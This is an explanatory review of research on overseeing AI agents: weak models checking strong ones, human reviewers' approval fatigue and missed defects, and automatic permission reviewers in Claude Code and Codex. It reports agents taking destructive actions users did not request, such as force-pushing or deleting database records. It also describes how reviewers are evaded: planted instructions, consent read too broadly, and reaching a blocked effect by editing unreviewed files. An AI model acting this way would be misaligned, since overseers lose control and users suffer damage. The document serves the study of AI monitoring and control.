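Another approach is to stop judging the argument as a whole and test pieces of it. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a checker questions a model about one fixed claim and accepts the claim only after enough small checks have passed. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the checker carries out correctly, *c* the lowest chance that the checker does carry it out correctly, and *a* the lowest chance that an honest model supplies what the check needs. If these are the same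 in every round, then after *n* checks

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))^*n*,

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (*ac*)^*n*.

Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, and *a* and *c* are both 99%. Five checks limit false acceptances to 3.3% and guarantee that at least 90% of true claims pass. With 20 checks, false acceptances become negligible, but the guaranteed pass rate for true claims drops to 67%, because each extra check gives an honest answer another chance to fail. The formula therefore sets both a minimum and a maximum number of checks for a review.

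The value of *q* has to come from the task. If a conference timetable breaks only one of its 100 requirements, checking a requirement at random exposes the fault 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who performs 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 checks to reduce false acceptances to 5%. The theory is about human reviewers, but its values for *a* and *c* are assumptions that nobody has yet measured in people.

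The researchers also report simulations in which a weaker model questions a stronger one and then accepts or rejects its answer. The formulas do not apply to these simulations because they did not use prescribed checks. The table shows how often the weaker model accepted the stronger model's first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is harder.

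| Questions | Answering model | Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
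| HLE | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the science questions, Haiku's approval was good evidence that Sonnet was right. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval was not evidence that Sonnet was right. A company that tested this pair on routine refunds could badly misjudge how it would handle complicated ones.

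Planted errors can also make a checker look better than it is. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 science questions, Haiku accepted 6% to 9% of them, compared with 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes. The numbers are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, where the checker is also likely to struggle, while planted ones fall on easy questions too.

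### Four conditions and the results against them

Together, these experiments suggest that a check is more reliable when the checker can test the answer, makes different mistakes from the agent it checks, can see the evidence, and is not much less capable than that agent, though each condition has exceptions.

Easy-to-test answers help only if the checker tests them. Programs are among the easiest things to check, yet the critic made no difference in two of the three programming pairings, where judges largely stopped checking for themselves. Conversely, Gemini 3.1 Pro could still tell GPT-5.5's right answers from its wrong ones on an exam where Haiku could not do this for Sonnet. The refund company can make testing more likely by asking specific questions that prompt the checker to look up a record, such as "Was order 8812 delivered, and on what date?", rather than "Does this claim seem valid?",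 which invites an opinion.

Whether models make different mistakes matters less when one of them has the specific job of finding fault. Elasky and colleagues used the same model as proposer and critic, and the critic still exposed errors that the judge had missed. But a copy cannot be expected to catch a misunderstanding it shares, and adding more checkers does not solve this by itself. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) formed panels of three to seven model judges, and no method of combining their views significantly improved accuracy. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, so variety helped the better arguments win, but not enough to clearly improve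 the group's accuracy.

Access to the evidence explains much of debate's early success, and it is easy to provide. The refund company can show its checker the order record instead of the agent's summary of it. But evidence is of little use to a checker that can't interpret it. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the judges saw every question in full but were right only a fifth of the time without help.

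Evidence also suggests that debate can help without hidden documents. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges, about half of whom began with a mistaken view of the topic, improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy after reading a debate. Hearing from a single consultant did not help them. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Both models started out far more accurate than the people, so they had fewer errors for a debate to correct and more right answers for it to overturn. The human judges' accuracy after debate is still too low for approving payments.

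The size of the capability gap is the least dependable of the four conditions. Engels and colleagues found that wider gaps generally make oversight harder. But in the experiment with critics, Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points although it could solve only one puzzle in eight alone, while gpt-oss-20B gained almost nothing from a model only slightly better than itself. A weak judge can benefit from a much stronger critic if it can test the critic's claims. General benchmark scores don't show whether this is true of a particular pair of models.

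A company can measure how often a checker catches its agent's honest mistakes by giving the checker past claims that the agent got wrong, mixed with claims it got right. If the checker catches 140 of 200 errors, its true catch rate on claims like these is probably between 63% and 76%. The result applies only to that agent, that checker and that kind of claim, so the company needs to repeat the test when it replaces either model or gives them harder work.

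## Experiments on people checking AI agents

Most of the arrangements described so far send their riskiest decisions to a person. The refund company does this with payments above $100, and Article 14 requires it in some form for high-risk systems. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people who work with AI systems, but far fewer on people who supervise agents.

### People with AI compared with either alone

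Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well the two did together. Because the experiments scored performance in different units, the researchers converted every comparison to Hedges' *g*:

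*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

The 106 experiments gave 370 of these differences, or effect sizes. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). An organisation that knew which was better would, on average, have done best to use that one alone.

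*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies, extract results and update the totals as new papers appear. In its October 2026 run, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Only 171 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

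The two reviews share almost no studies, so the pattern does not seem limited to older AI. The automated review could contain mistakes, because the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also had a model from a different family check a larger sample, but they acknowledge that different models can misread a paper in the same way.

### Why relative skill matters

The averages include both gains and losses. In the 2024 review, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

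In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the result depended on what the person did when the two disagreed. Suppose an agent judges 90% of yes-or-no refund claims correctly, a person judges 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on about 34% of claims, and the agent is right in 79% of those disagreements. The person improves on the agent only by choosing the right side in more than 79% of disagreements, which is a lot to expect of someone who judges 70% of claims correctly. If the accuracies are reversed, the person can reach 79% by ignoring the agent, and can do better by switching to the agent's answer in a few well-chosen cases.

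Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite a study that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI alone.

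A reviewer who helps today may therefore start to lower accuracy as the agent improves. Approving or rejecting an action is a choice among fixed options, and human-AI combinations did worse on such tasks (*g* = −0.27) than on tasks where people created something (*g* = 0.19, though that gain could be due to chance). But these scores count all mistakes equally, so a reviewer who wrongly blocks ten small refunds and stops one $5,000 fraud lowers the agent's accuracy even though the company saves money.

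Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having both decide everything. Only three of the 106 experiments gave them separate parts of a task in advance, which is too few to settle the question. In the newer review, combinations that divided the work did better, although Vaccaro and colleagues note that those experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Programmers and silent defects

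Checking finished work is harder than choosing between two answers, because the reviewer first has to think of what might be wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied this with 36 programmers, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The software ran automatic checks on the agent's code, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions.

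Each participant did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two more, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their solutions scored, and then did the other three.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Their confidence ratings barely indicated which defects they had missed. For 34 of the 43 missed defects (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

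Few of these people had skipped the review. The table shows how far they got in the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| Stage of the review | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest drop was between the first two stages, where people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from the customer's balance. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, the participant produced evidence of the defect but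 did not understand it.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, as the meta-analyses would suggest. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they fixed a defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their on-screen activity could therefore be wrong about which ones were careful.

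A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because only six people saw the tasks in that second order.

The detection rates are specific to these defects. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another, a difference in difficulty that the researchers had not noticed during the pilot. The tasks were also short exercises, and several participants said they would have checked more carefully had the stakes been higher.

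### A clearer account of the agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display could show reviewers where to look. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study used the agent's normal display, a long log of its steps with screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate but still did not get the right answer.

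In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, or a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. However, each summary came with its own set of questions, which may explain some of the difference.

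Participants' comments help explain the flowchart's poor result. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that the agent visited the aquarium's website, looked up the prices and did the sum, which is a sensible plan, but it does not draw attention to a price that the agent made up.

The third study tested a display that combined the specification with the full log and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this display and four with the normal one. Those who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the normal one (*g* = −0.65). Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the normal one (*g* = 0.18), a difference that the researchers do not consider meaningful. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average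 confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the normal one (*g* = 0.85).

These estimates are rough because there were so few participants. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence barely excludes it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement contributed to the misplaced confidence. They had prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. In the refund system, a display made this way would put a green tick next to the false "verified".

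### Approving one command after another

Programmers who use coding agents often approve or reject individual commands before the agent runs them, as well as reviewing finished work. After many approval prompts, people stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people block dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

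These rates are worse than those Turan assumed in the simulation of a tired reviewer. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes at first and always caught at least 20% of dangerous actions, while the real testers caught fewer than 20% from the start. Much of the problem therefore arose before fatigue could have built up.

Programmers at work might do better than the testers, who used an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage their own projects. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate fatigue, since testers who answered more than 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Anthropic gives no figure for how often testers blocked harmless commands. It also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

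A browser game by Alex Wauters collected many more decisions under less controlled conditions. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, people played more than 40,000 times and made about 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about a third of the threats, but missed some kinds much more often than others.

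| Kind of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting everything on a disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the computer's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

The command players missed most often ran a script with an ordinary name. The script sent data to an outside server, and 64.7% of players approved the command even though the script's contents appeared in the agent's history just above the prompt. A command with a familiar name can do something different after an earlier change to the files. Players missed three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run untrusted code.

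Players also blocked many safe commands. In 45% of cases, they rejected a routine command that clears out old program files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Even blocking one in five would be impractical in ordinary work. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer with that block rate would stop about 200 safe commands for every threat.

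The game is weaker evidence than an experiment despite its size. Its players chose to take part, and many probably came from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where the game drew attention. They may know more about security than most users of coding agents, or may enjoy timed games. Having more plays reduces random error without making the players more typical, and someone who played ten times is counted ten times. Misses also rose towards the end of each run, but nobody assigned players to shorter or longer runs, so the cause could be tiredness or rushing to finish in time. The comparison between kinds of threat is more useful, because players faced all of them under the same rules.

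The game also made threats easier to find in one respect, because players knew to look for them and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. Anthropic's testers were not warned and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. That may be why players caught two thirds of threats and testers caught about one in seven, though the commands and the people were different too.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

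Automation bias and confirmation bias could explain why reviewers approve bad work. Automation bias is the overreliance on machines that Article 14 tells overseers to watch for in themselves. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, whether or not the belief came from a machine. In the refund system, a reviewer with automation bias sees "verified" and never opens the order record. A reviewer with confirmation bias opens it, finds the delivery date that fits the customer's story, and passes over a note that the company has already sent a replacement.

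*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge answers from a model they know is usually right. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and grammar in the invented language Lojban, before and after questioning a language model. The model's first answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

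Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%. Participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, raising the odds they gave it by an average factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Some resisted a wrong answer, usually by asking questions until the model contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would not work against a model that was wrong but consistent.

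The second experiment gave people internet access and more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. For each question, all of them saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to research. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

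Deferring to the model was reasonable in itself, since a person who is right 55% of the time gains 20 percentage points by always accepting the answers of a model that is right 75% of the time. But a reviewer who always defers adds nothing to the model, and these participants did no better than the model alone, even after 20 minutes of research. They were not experts and the models are now old, so a clerk who knows the company's refund rules might do better. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. They found that the people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked, but this advantage shrinks as models learn more.

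### Arguments for both answers

One way to counter confirmation bias is to make people consider the opposite view. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues had half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. Over all questions, these participants scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, which is promising for reviewers whose job is to catch errors, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

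In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments did this and still ended up deferring, so it was clearly not enough. It may have helped somewhat, but neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped this step.

### Planted errors

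Mitchell and colleagues also collect other proposals for keeping reviewers effective, but don't test them. One is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. The refund company could occasionally add a fake claim with a mismatched card number to the queue, and give a reviewer who approves it a break or more training.

This works as a measurement. It is essentially what Anthropic's vendor did, and approving the prompt caused no harm because only its text was false. But the company would need many planted claims. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, their true catch rate could be from about 48% to 85%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, as they seemed to be for the AI checker in the experiment by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc.

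It is less certain whether planted errors keep people alert. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, and one said the results had made him suspect a trap. But all the programmers saw their results, so practice could explain the improvement just as well. If the effect of a visible failure fades after a single correct task, the company would have to plant errors very often. Mitchell and colleagues add that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could end up using the scores to judge staff.

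### Rotation and breaks

If attention declines over a session, shorter sessions should help. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, sharing long jobs among several people, and moving reviewers between tasks. None of the experiments described here compared reviewers who rotated with those who did not.

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. As a rough estimate, if rotating reviewers kept them all at the early rate, a company could more than triple the later rate, but more than four in five dangerous commands would still get through.

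Rotation might do more for skill than for attention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": people who only supervise a machine lose the practice they need to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, which at the refund company would mean deciding some claims from scratch. The idea is plausible because, in the 2024 review, people and AI together beat the AI alone, on average, only where the people were more skilled than the AI. But testing it would take months, and the experiments on agents lasted only about a session.

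### Reviewers with nothing to gain from approval

The person who approves each of a coding agent's steps is also the user who wants the job finished, so every rejection delays their own work. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving the review to someone who does not benefit when the agent's work is approved. At the refund company, this would rule out a reviewer whose bonus depends on how many claims are closed per hour.

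The nearest evidence concerns rewards for doing well. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, telling participants they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning didn't significantly affect their accuracy. In the second, people who joined later received $15 for each correct answer and did about as well as earlier participants, who received a flat fee. Better incentives evidently can't replace missing knowledge. But these participants had no reason to favour approval, so the results don't show what happens when a company removes such a reason.

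### Showing effects instead of commands

A reviewer who sees "run the analysis script" has to work out what the script will do. The software could instead state the effect, such as "this will send a report to an outside server". Similarly, "Approve refund for order 8812?" could become "This will pay $95 to a card that was not used for order 8812."

The specification display comes closest to testing this idea, because it directed attention to the result rather than the agent's steps. In the small study, it appeared to help people find errors faster, but it did not clearly help them find more. In the browser game, most players approved the disguised script with its contents in view, so making the information available is not enough. A statement of the effect in the prompt itself would be harder to overlook, but the game did not include one.

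Asking people to approve larger units of work may also help. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes but only 3% of single permission prompts. People engage more with plans, but they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step.

The source of the description matters as much as its wording. If the agent writes it, a planted instruction can change both the action and its description, and the reviewer will read that the effect is harmless. The warning about the card should come from software that compares the payment with the company's own order records.

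## Measurements of automatic reviewers in deployed coding agents

Because people approve commands carelessly, three companies that make coding agents have given much of the approval work to a second model. Anthropic released its automatic reviewer in March 2026, and OpenAI followed in April. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, also has one. All three have published figures based partly on their own employees' work with agents. The figures cover conditions that test questions can't reproduce, but each company chose its own data and has a product to promote.

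### How auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before most actions that changed anything. Auto mode instead sorts actions into three tiers. The first tier runs without review and contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends any advance approval broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule that allows all Python commands, because the most dangerous actions would otherwise bypass the reviewer.

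The second tier contains edits to files inside the project folder. These also run without review, because programmers can inspect and undo them with version control. All other actions, including shell commands, web requests and starting sub-agents, are in the third tier and go to the reviewer. At launch, the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage runs only occasionally.

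Anthropic gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead the reviewer. For example, an agent might write that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. The reviewer also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, where planted instructions usually are. A separate program scans those contents and warns the agent if they look like an attack. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and the file and web contents made the reviewer worse at catching unauthorized actions. Giving it only the actions produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

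Without this material, the reviewer can't check some of the information the agent acts on. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. At the refund company, such a reviewer would never read the false "verified", but it also couldn't find out whether the claim was true.

### Checks on sub-agents

A sub-agent receives its task from the orchestrator where a user's message would normally be, so a reviewer watching only the sub-agent would treat the whole task as authorized by the user. Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited the same confusion in their attack on teams of CaMeL agents. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the orchestrator hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's original request, and can refuse the handover.

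The automatic reviewer reviews the sub-agent's full list of actions again when the sub-agent returns its work, because the sub-agent may have read a planted instruction while working. At this point the reviewer can only attach a warning to the results, so the orchestrator still receives them and has to decide what to do.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If no user is present, it stops. The limit matters because each retry gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time.

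### Anthropic's March figures

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Stage | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
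| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reverses about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had correctly flagged. This trade is better when dangerous actions are rarer. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the reasoning stage prevents about 810 needless blocks in every 10,000 actions and lets through about one more dangerous action. At that rate, the stage is worth having unless one missed dangerous action does more harm than about 800 needless blocks.

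At the same assumed frequency, the full system would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions, along with 40 harmless ones, so most blocks would still be mistakes. Anthropic can tolerate this because a mistaken block usually requires one more attempt from the agent and doesn't interrupt the user.

The 17% miss rate is less precise than the other final figures. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the reviewer may be worse at catching those.

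### Consent read too broadly

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code). The agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the project's recorded history, something the user did not ask for. In other cases, the reviewer took the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one.

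Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits. People rarely list everything they are willing to allow. A reviewer that required explicit permission for every step would block much of the work that users expect, while one that infers permission will sometimes approve actions the user didn't mean to allow. A manager at the refund company who writes "please sort out order 8812" has probably authorized a replacement, but it is less clear that she has authorized a $400 refund.

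Narrower permissions can settle some of these cases in advance. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, that auto mode is designed never to approve, even at the user's request. The user has to run such a command personally or leave auto mode. This resembles the "never" tier in permission schemes, except that enforcement still depends partly on a model's judgement about whether an action belongs in the category.

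### The 93% approval rate

Anthropic justified auto mode partly by reporting in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, it gave the figure as 97%. The prompts therefore seldom stop anything, but users aren't necessarily careless, because most requests are probably harmless. If 2% of requests deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would still approve the other 98%.

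OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of requests, which OpenAI presents as evidence that the reviewer is convenient. Without knowing how many of the requests were dangerous, readers can't tell from an approval rate whether a reviewer is using good judgement or not paying attention. The experiment in which paid testers blocked only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention. The increase from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, since Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures in the same way. And because the figure is an average over prompts, readers can't use it to determine how many users approve everything.

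### Anthropic's later evidence

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on its individual and team plans, and supported the decision with several new tests. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default for all interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved. It missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (11%), and the testers blocked only 6 of those (about 5%). If the testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have blocked about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a person and a model can make correlated errors, as two models can. A company would gain very little by having an inattentive person review the commands that auto mode allows.

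Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each for how much harm occurred and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The rates also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

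The safety company Apollo Research then inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic could not study, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

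### Independent tests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that made the user's aim clear but didn't specify exactly what to change or how far the agent could go. They used 128 prompts about running software systems and judged 253 actions that changed something. In Anthropic's own test too, auto mode had the most trouble when the user's consent was unclear in this way.

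Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, partly because it doesn't review edits inside the project folder, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. For example, an agent that lacked the usual command for removing old files often got the same effect by editing the file that recorded the system's state. The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it received. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks a blocked action was no more likely to be dangerous than one it allowed.

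Ji, Li and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different tasks. Their test used only ambiguous requests, which make up an unknown share of ordinary use. People might also disagree about what some of those requests allowed. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since then.

Automatic reviewers have a different weakness when the text of a command doesn't reveal its effect. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a common command that clears out old program files and rebuilds the program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate, but in another the same command deletes the original code because someone wrote the project's build file that way.

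Auto mode was tested on 682 programming tasks that could lead to harm, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. Because neither model is Anthropic's, the results reflect auto mode's design and rules more than the product with Anthropic's own models. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no reviewer, although the runs without a reviewer used different agent software. In another 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly damaged a file. Auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of these.

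Wu and colleagues propose running each command first in an isolated copy of the project. Software records what changed and gives the reviewer a short report, and the system then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code with this one, harm fell to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and 6.9% on the second. They also tried harmless versions of the tools in their own agent software. The reviewer wrongly blocked 61.8% of these without the report and 1.0% with it.

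This is the automatic version of showing a human reviewer an action's effect instead of its command, and for automatic reviewers there is direct evidence that it helps. It works only for effects that stay inside the copy, so the researchers disconnected the copy from the network. A payment or an email can't be tested this way unless software simulates the outside service. An attacker could also write a tool that behaves well until it is outside the copy, but neither set of tasks included such a tool.

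### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain folders and run local commands but can't use the network by default. Actions inside the sandbox aren't reviewed, but Codex has to ask before doing anything outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second agent can answer these requests in place of the user.

Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, Codex's receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, though not its private reasoning. It can also look things up before deciding, but rarely does. The extra material could help it judge where a value came from, but may also expose it to planted text and the agent's justifications. Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. A user can override a denial for one action, but the reviewer considers the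 action again and may still refuse.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate how automatic review works with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of those and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

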